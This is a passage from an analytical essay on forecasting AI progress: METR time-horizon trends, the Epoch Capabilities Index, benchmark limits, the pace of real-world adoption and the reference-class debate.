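where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the system's chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. For 80% success, (t/h)^β must equal one quarter, and if β is 0.6, *t* is about a tenth of *h*. A system with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would then have a one-hour horizon at 80%.

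The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and a system usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In its January update, METR (2026) put an early version of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes on this measure and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. That 91-fold rise is about 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one roughly every five months. METR's own fit, which also uses the leading models in between, gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months. The estimate depends heavily on the period chosen. It is 196 days if the fit starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The longer period includes years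 when progress may have been slower for reasons that no longer apply, while the shorter one contains few models.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This roughly agrees with the older figures. Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or about a year at four months each.

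If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every *d* months, it will be 40 × 2^(m/d) hours *m* months later. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (newest figure) | 400 hours | 4,100 hours | summer 2028 |
| 4.3 months (fit since 2023) | 280 hours | 1,900 hours | late 2028 |
| 6.5 months (fit since 2019) | 145 hours | 520 hours | late 2029 |

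The last step is to widen the range, because the starting point of 40 hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Applying that factor to the slowest and fastest rows gives a range of about 60 to 930 hours for November 2027, or a week and a half to 23 weeks of work.

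An error in the starting point matters less for dates than for hours. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date of any milestone by about five months at the middle rate. The choice of doubling time matters more, moving the working-year milestone by well over a year. ErnestScribbler's result is reassuring about the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remained untested.

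Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The longest horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. Recent progress looked faster, so Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours, with an 80% chance of staying below 40. By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the estimate for the leading models was near 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range, so the forecast had the direction right but underestimated the pace.

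### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons depend on a few hundred tasks, mostly in programming. The research group Epoch AI maintains a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals about four months' progress at the usual rate, and Epoch reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 11 November that the new score was above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

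A difference of a few points on this scale is weak evidence. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below Epoch's later figure for the same model. A single number also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The index is therefore better for judging progress over a year or two than for ranking two models released in the same month.

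### Benchmarks wear out, and companies can train for them

A benchmark stops being informative when the best systems solve nearly all of it. METR's January suite had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In a March note on the method, METR (2026) called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty and noted that none was longer than 30 hours. By May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's abilities. METR judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic.

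METR responded to this problem by adding longer tasks in November. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because having skilled people spend weeks on each one is slow and expensive. The "working week" in the projection above is therefore partly a judgment about how long the work would take.

Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale also don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 came from crossing this range. Outside it, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the effect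 does not contribute to growth from one hour to five, or from five to forty.

Companies can also train towards a test. According to the LessWrong essay *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only six results on the two-to-four-hour tasks in METR's original suite, mostly from contests in which players break into a practice computer system to find hidden text. Descriptions of the tasks are public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, even if the model got no better at other work.

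METR's suite is larger now, and its staff review suspicious runs for cheating. A company would also find it hard to train for every benchmark at once. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability, including the ECI, and together they pointed to faster progress from about 2024. But the measures may share a bias, because reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch accepts that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Agreement between benchmarks is therefore good evidence of progress on checkable tasks, but weaker evidence about everything else.

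### Money, chips and electricity

Scaling laws describe what happens when a developer adds computing power, not whether the developer can afford it. A training budget of $1 billion that grew two and a half times a year would reach about $100 billion after five years, and few companies could sustain that growth for long. Data centres also need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. Trends in other technologies have stopped for similar reasons. Passenger aircraft got faster for decades until about 1960, but flying faster than sound used too much fuel, and today's airliners cruise at about the speed of the first large jets.

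Supporters of extrapolation reply that better methods can partly replace computing power. Developers learn to train equally good models with less of it, so capability can keep rising after budgets level off. But researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence from 2026 rules out a strong version of the view that computing power is a bottleneck, since extra research labour from AI has already sped up progress without a shortage of computing power cancelling the gain. Such a shortage could still slow progress later. Some improvements may also appear only when developers train larger models, in which case a freeze on spending would slow research too.

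The trend line measures only results, so a forecaster could not tell from it alone if growth in spending slowed. A forecaster who extends the line by one year assumes that the data centres now under construction will open, but one who extends it by ten years assumes that someone will pay for several further rounds of much larger ones.

### Does a high score mean useful work?

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a system can do any day's work. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. A new employee or a freelancer could do them without knowing the company, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions. METR found that the systems it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program scored it.

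Tests on real work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment, such as one where models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations they designed useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

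In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizon on employees' real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons estimated for the same models from the ECI and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

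These ratios depend heavily on the 80% standard. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over were impossible, because of a missing file or a contradictory request, even a perfect system would only just reach 80% on the shortest tasks. Naam's critics have raised this problem and suggested that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be well ahead of the other two companies. The size of the gap is not well supported, but there is good evidence for its direction, since METR, Epoch and OpenAI all found that models do worse on real or open-ended work than on checkable tasks.

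If the gap between benchmarks and real work stayed constant, even a large one would only cause a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 to 4.3 months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark by 18 to 22 months. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, which supports a constant gap. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies. If that continued, benchmark extrapolations would become less useful every year. Four months of data from one company cannot settle the question, but the same measurements a year from now could. Neither result would show how quickly businesses adopt working tools, which is a slower process with its own history.

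### What a break in the trend would look like

On a logarithmic chart, steady doubling is a straight line, so a break in the trend would appear as a bend. The worked example gives a rough test. If the leading models' horizon were still below 60 hours in November 2027, the trend would have broken, because even the slowest doubling time combined with a starting estimate 2.3 times too high would not explain the shortfall. A single disappointing model would not be enough to show a break, since companies release models irregularly and the estimates are noisy.

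By December 2026 the trend on checkable tasks had broken upward, not downward. Epoch dates the break to the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. METR's doubling times are also shorter when the fit starts later. Some of this gain may be temporary. Developers at first spent little on the reinforcement learning behind these models and could increase that spending quickly, but once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

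There may have been a second upward break at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared recent and earlier progress on the company's internal version of the ECI. The pace had roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public time horizons don't clearly confirm the speed-up either. The newest doubling time is 3.6 months, which is longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) that METR calculated in January for the period since 2024.

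Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure might be nearer two. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

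If the effect compounds, a straight-line forecast will be too low, and a simple extrapolation of the acceleration leads Cotra to AI far beyond human ability within a year. That extrapolation is much less secure than the doubling itself, because it extends a change in the growth rate that has lasted about a year at one company and assumes that each gain in capability will keep producing a large enough gain in research. Davidson now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner than before, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power. In September METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research (METR 2026).

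## The argument from how slowly earlier technologies spread

Even if the leading models' time horizons keep doubling for years, offices, hospitals and factories could change slowly, because a firm has to turn a new ability into a reliable product and then reorganise its work before it gains much. Some writers on AI therefore compare it with electricity, computers and shipping containers, which took decades to change the economy profoundly. They don't expect AI to fail, since every technology in their reference class succeeded.

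The best-known version is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, as a powerful tool that people adopt gradually and can keep under control. Hanson gives an economist's version in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, where GPT stands for "general purpose technology", an invention with uses throughout the economy. Brooks argues from decades of building and selling robots.

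This argument is compatible with fast progress in AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it would hold even if researchers could improve AI methods arbitrarily fast. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in their essay surged. They replied in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they had named after the essay, that people shouldn't agree with them because of a weak release or disagree because of a breakthrough. Ten days before the Riemann proof, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, so the proof is not evidence against them.

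### From an invention to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it. People and firms then decide to use the products. Finally, use spreads through society, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation.

Their main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric generators had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who simply switched to electric power gained little. Productivity rose when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more autonomy. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment.

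Brooks gives a different time scale for each part of a new technology's spread. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype spreads much faster. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, but a year later nearly every AI advertisement on the buses was for them. Deployment at scale takes twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale. Even free software has spread slowly. Linux was released in 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Brooks thinks people make bad forecasts by confusing these time scales, as when they see a new method improve every six months and expect the economy to change at that rate.

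These histories are good evidence that large economic effects have usually come late. They are weaker evidence about how long each stage must take, because the writers picked their own examples and did not look for technologies that spread quickly. A reader of Overcoming Bias gave smartphone apps as an example of one that did, since they changed daily life within about five years. The reply was that economic growth is no higher than before. Both points can be right, because people can take up a product quickly without raising output much.

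### Why a product takes longer than a demonstration

A demonstration needs to succeed only once, while a product must almost never fail. If a robot fails half the time and its makers film ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The video of that success would look the same as a video of a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Brooks adds, in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, that graduate students look after the robot during a laboratory demonstration, whereas a customer has nobody to do that on the 8,354th attempt.

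Software demonstrations can leave out the same information. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and that Google had not released the code or said how many retries the work took. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for long periods almost unaided.

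Conditions can also change between the test and the real task. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do when they suspect sepsis.

Brooks's rule for robotics is that reaching 99.9% reliability takes ten or more years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration, and each further nine takes ten more. The last column below applies these rates to a taxi service with 400,000 rides a week.

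| Years after the demonstration | Success rate | Failures per thousand trials | Failed rides per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 99.9% | 1 | 400 |
| 20 or more | 99.99% | 0.1 | 40 |
| 30 or more | 99.999% | 0.01 | 4 |

Each further decade removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. The rule summarises Brooks's experience, and he has published no data set to support it. One case he knows at first hand loosely fits the first step. Brooks recalls in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that in 1985 he and a French team independently published the same idea for how a robot can map its surroundings, correcting its map whenever it recognises a place it has already visited. Hundreds of people then worked on the method, and it took about thirty years to start becoming practical.

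### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a long gap between demonstration and service. In 1987 Brooks heard a talk that showed the engineer Ernst Dickmanns's car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, in which driverless cars had to follow traffic rules on a closed course of streets. Brooks thinks this contest made the public see such cars as practical. In 2012 he rode in a Google prototype onto Highway 101 and safely back. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. By February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its 3,000 vehicles were giving over 400,000 rides a week. That was 39 years after the Munich drive and 14 years after Brooks's first ride.

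Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data and then better software. AlphaZero went through this loop in hours. The cars took more than two decades, because each round on public roads could be only a little more ambitious than the last. Some faults appeared only in service. For example, Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo cars that crowded into a car park at night and honked at one another incessantly. Companies that moved faster did worse. Cruise lost its licence and then shut down, and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

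Whether Brooks's rule fits this history depends on which demonstration we count from. If we count from the Munich motorway in 1987, cars should have reached 99.9% in about 1997 and 99.99% in about 2007, which is much too early for city streets. If we count from the Urban Challenge in 2007, they should have reached 99.9% in about 2017, close to when Waymo's service began. The rule refers to a demonstration of the target task, so 2007 is the better starting point for a city taxi, though this is easier to see in hindsight than it was in 1987.

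The rule also doesn't specify what counts as a failure. If it means leaving a passenger in the wrong place, as happened to Brooks in August, succeeding on 99.9% of rides may be good enough to sell. If we instead count deaths per mile, human drivers in the United States fail about once in 80 million miles. That is nearly eight nines, which would take sixty years to reach under Brooks's rule. But Kapoor and colleagues already describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. A car can avoid many accidents by stopping when it is uncertain, though this may delay the trip.

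People then deal with some of the delays. Waymo has about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the helpers, who work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, advise the cars but do not drive them. Only a response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. Senator Markey's office investigated the practice and objected that overseas helpers bring safety, security and privacy risks. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* offers a general rule that most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the loop. The remote helpers are a poor reason to call the service fake, since 70 people could not drive 3,000 cars, but its success is partly due to them.

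### Does the rule hold for software?

Brooks wrote his rule for robots, and his explanation suggests that it might not apply to software. A computer carries out a program's instructions the same way every time, so a program tends to fail only where it interacts with the outside world, such as a person or a network connection, while a robot interacts with the outside world all the time. A company can also send a repaired program to every user overnight. Language models fall between conventional software and robots. They run on ordinary computers, but no programmer wrote out their behaviour as instructions, and they have to handle whatever people type.

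How easily someone can catch a failure matters most. A mathematician has to find a proof only once, and Lean rejects the wrong attempts, so a thousand failures before the Riemann proof would have taken only computing time and patience. In such work the successful demonstration is already the finished product. A programmer with thorough automated tests is in a similar position, but when a company's agent books travel or answers customers, each mistake reaches somebody. A single flaw in widely used software can expose the records of millions of people.

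METR's success curve gives a rough estimate of how long software might need to become highly reliable. For 99.9% success on a task of length *t*, (t/h)^β must equal 1/999, where *h* is the 50% time horizon. If β is 0.6, *t* is about a hundred-thousandth of *h*, so a system with a 40-hour horizon would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take a person about a second and a half. Reaching 99.9% on one-hour tasks would take a 50% horizon of 100,000 hours. That is about eleven more doublings, which would take four years at 4.3 months each. Each further nine would take about two more years, compared with the ten years Brooks allows.

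This calculation extends the curve far beyond anything METR has measured, so the dates are only illustrative. But it shows that reliable products can take a long time to arrive even when the trend is fast, and that the wait could be several times shorter than in robotics. Firms don't need to wait for 99.9% reliability where people check the results.

### How quickly people took up chatbots and coding tools

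Supporters of a faster forecast reply that generative AI is already spreading unusually quickly. In a survey of about 5,000 people reported by Fortune (2024), 40% of US adults had used it less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Only 20% had used personal computers three years after they went on sale. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the survey but object to the comparison, because personal computers were expensive and chatbots are free to try. Most people in the survey used AI rarely, so it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive in those hours, as the estimate implies, national labour productivity rises by only 0.125% to 0.875%. They also point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, and that nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning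 models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. The barrier in that case was habit, since the better models were already available.

Coding is a stronger case for fast uptake. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 Python developers, which found that AI had helped write around a third of new functions in the United States by the end of 2024. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Programmers can test AI's output within minutes and undo mistakes, which doctors often cannot do.

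All these figures date from 2025 or earlier, before the strongest coding agents, so they are better evidence about where AI spreads first than about how widely people use it now. More recent accounts of daily life still describe a modest effect. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026), who works in AI and believes a revolution has begun, still calls AI a "rounding error" in everyday life.

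### More code, but few more releases

The most detailed evidence on what happens after adoption also comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. It compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work alone on a task. With all three in use, output rose as follows.

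| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink towards the end of the process because people still review changes, decide what to build and publish the result. The researchers describe this with an *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. They estimate 0.25, which means that AI's code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. Suppose that the two count equally, with code *X* and human effort *H* both starting at 1. Output is then

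Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *X* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying *X* by ten raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited supply of code. On these assumptions, only more people or faster reviewing can raise output further.

The most quoted comparison, 180% more commits against 30% more releases, somewhat exaggerates the gap. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which by design cannot publish software. The 30% therefore comes from autocomplete and interactive agents, which raised commits by 140%, so the gap is still large. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies, and it cannot directly measure whether each release got better.

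In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Either way, people's time is a further limit, since it does not grow with the number of apps.

### Could AI speed up its own spread?

The study supports the argument from earlier technologies only as long as people keep doing the slow steps. The economist Andrew McAfee, whom Hanson quotes, expects generative AI to have faster effects than steam or electricity because it travels over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that adding economic value takes much more than that. A reader then raised the harder objection that electricity could not redesign a factory, but AI might do much of the reorganising itself. Hanson replied that AI was nowhere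 near able to do so soon. Reorganising factories took decades with electricity, so much of the disagreement depends on whether AI could do that work.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a related criticism. It accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A gradual start fits both a slow spread over fifty years and a slow beginning followed by rapid change, so the economic record so far does not show which is happening. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that the writer Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI would affect jobs slowly, because economic growth had been average, US unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Those facts count against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but not against the view that the effects will begin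 once AI can do the remaining steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. In 2025 they acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends it as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improvement as his example. Even then, he doesn't expect any single laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work, because many of the limits lie outside the technology. New drugs, for instance, need clinical trials that take years, however quickly AI designs the molecules.

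The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which suggests that AI already speeds up research a great deal. But when Kapoor and colleagues asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Hanson would look instead at growth and workforce statistics. When a reader suggested a bet on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, Hanson said he would bet that neither would go far outside its usual range.

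## The argument that no reference class fits

In his bet, Hanson judges AI by past growth and employment figures. Brooks would look at earlier research fashions, and METR at its chart of recent models. Some writers conclude from such disagreements that advanced AI has no suitable reference class, and that forecasters should instead reason about how it works. Philosophers encountered the underlying difficulty long before it came up in debates about AI.

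### One case, many classes

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as frequency, described the "problem of the reference class". Any single event belongs to many classes, and the same outcome may be common in one and rare in another. Readers of *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous user taw, discussed the example of someone who meets a bear and could reason either that most land mammals are harmless or that most predators are dangerous. taw replied that most predators are tiny insects, so predators are an even safer class than land mammals, but that animals bigger than a person tend to be dangerous.

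Knowing how often something happens in each of two classes doesn't determine how often it happens among members of both. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 drivers under 25 crash in a given year, as do 200 of the 10,000 owners of a certain family car. If 100 people belong to both groups, their crash rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and no theorem of probability narrows that range.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer can do this by counting crashes among young owners of a particular car model. The advice helps an AI forecaster less, because each detail that makes a class more like today's systems also removes past cases, until only today's systems remain.

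Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects more than the definition of probability as frequency, to which people often limit it. It also affects the rival definitions, including probability as a degree of belief, whenever they are informative enough to guide anyone. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The probability that AI will transform the economy given that AI is in a boom is then different from the probability given that its abilities double every few months, and both can be correct. Hájek concedes that someone who has to act must still choose which condition to use.

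### Reference class tennis

In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw (2010) argued that people who believed a new world was about to arrive have always been wrong, and therefore gave a very low probability to the "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world by AI. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, replied that Hanson had picked a different class and reached a very different forecast. He called this *reference class tennis*, and offered another class himself to show how easy it is to do.

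| Player | Class | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Prophecies of a good or an evil age | No transformation |
| Hanson | Jumps in the rate of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The world economy comes to double every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | Changes in what does the designing | The origin of life, the start of human design | One system improves itself suddenly and very far |

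Whichever forecast comes true, people will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled the reference class used to make it. Yudkowsky suspects that people who argue from a reference class usually have their conclusion first and then look for a class to support it.

Yudkowsky accepts forecasts from past cases that closely resemble the new one. In one study, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the researchers asked about earlier essays, the students answered "one day before deadline". Predicting one day again makes sense because the same habits are probably at work. One of taw's readers explained that things that share visible features often share the hidden ones that determine how they develop. Yudkowsky objects that people use this method's success with homework to support comparing AI with farming, though nobody has shown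 what hidden feature those two share.

But a person who rejects every reference class by calling AI unprecedented has in effect classed it with the questions that theory answers best, and then no past case can count against that person's own theory. Hanson had already proposed a check on such claims, which Yudkowsky (2005) quotes in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Researchers could collect predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before, then count how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson chose this class with a good idea of what he would find in it, and asked why he had not chosen predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a ready-made list, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the cases that suited their thesis.

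That is a good objection to a list compiled from memory, but it is much weaker against one that includes, say, every such prediction printed in a certain magazine over fifty years. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 essay, Hanson added that people who reason from causes use categories too. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are also summaries that leave out detail, so anyone who relies on them should show how well earlier forecasts based on them turned out.

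### Dropping the phrase "outside view"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "outside view", which Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommends that people stop using. He recalled from hundreds of conversations that people used it for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, deferring to surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Cotra's model of when AI will transform the world appears on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of inside views.

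Kokotajlo worries that the good evidence for reference classes lends credibility to everything else called an "outside view". Someone who says that a forecast seems unlikely "on the outside view" may just find the idea weird, or may have real data. Tom Davidson, for example, used four reference classes in an estimate that Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* reports as an 8% chance by 2036 of AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

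Kokotajlo asks people to name their method instead of saying "outside view." In his terms, Marcus's comparison of the Riemann proof with Deep Blue is an *analogy*, which is like a reference class but with fewer cases and looser similarities, and METR's projections are trend extrapolation. Two reviewers of his post thought the phrase still marked a useful distinction, which one described as the difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. The other suggested asking speakers what they mean by it. That would bring most of the benefit without banning the phrase.

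### Events that have never happened

Human extinction has no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should therefore not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause it. They describe a spectrum of how well past cases fit the event being forecast. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's next toss. The choice of data might change an estimate of a driver's accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can accept. Greece's possible exit from the euro was harder to forecast, because it could have been compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. People have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is evidence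 about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they know how impact frequency varies with asteroid size, so they can estimate how often to expect one large enough to cause a global catastrophe. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and government, and nobody has an equally reliable model of either.

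Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) nevertheless uses reference classes to estimate the chance of human extinction from advanced AI by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how he interprets it. He concludes that concern about AI does not depend on speculation. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,600, which also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The range is too wide to help a government decide how much to spend, but it gives no grounds for treating the risk as zero.

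Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's track record can't show whether such small probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below ε = 0.01. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by ε²/3 on average on the questions below that floor. Those are only 1% of all questions, so the overall gap is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Luck in the outcomes moves the scores so much more that it would take about a trillion questions to detect the gap.

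That figure is for two forecasters answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and by my calculation roughly 80,000 questions would be enough, or about 800 if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%.

Skill at forecasting rare events is therefore measurable in principle, but nobody can test whether it would carry over from ordinary rare events to extinction.

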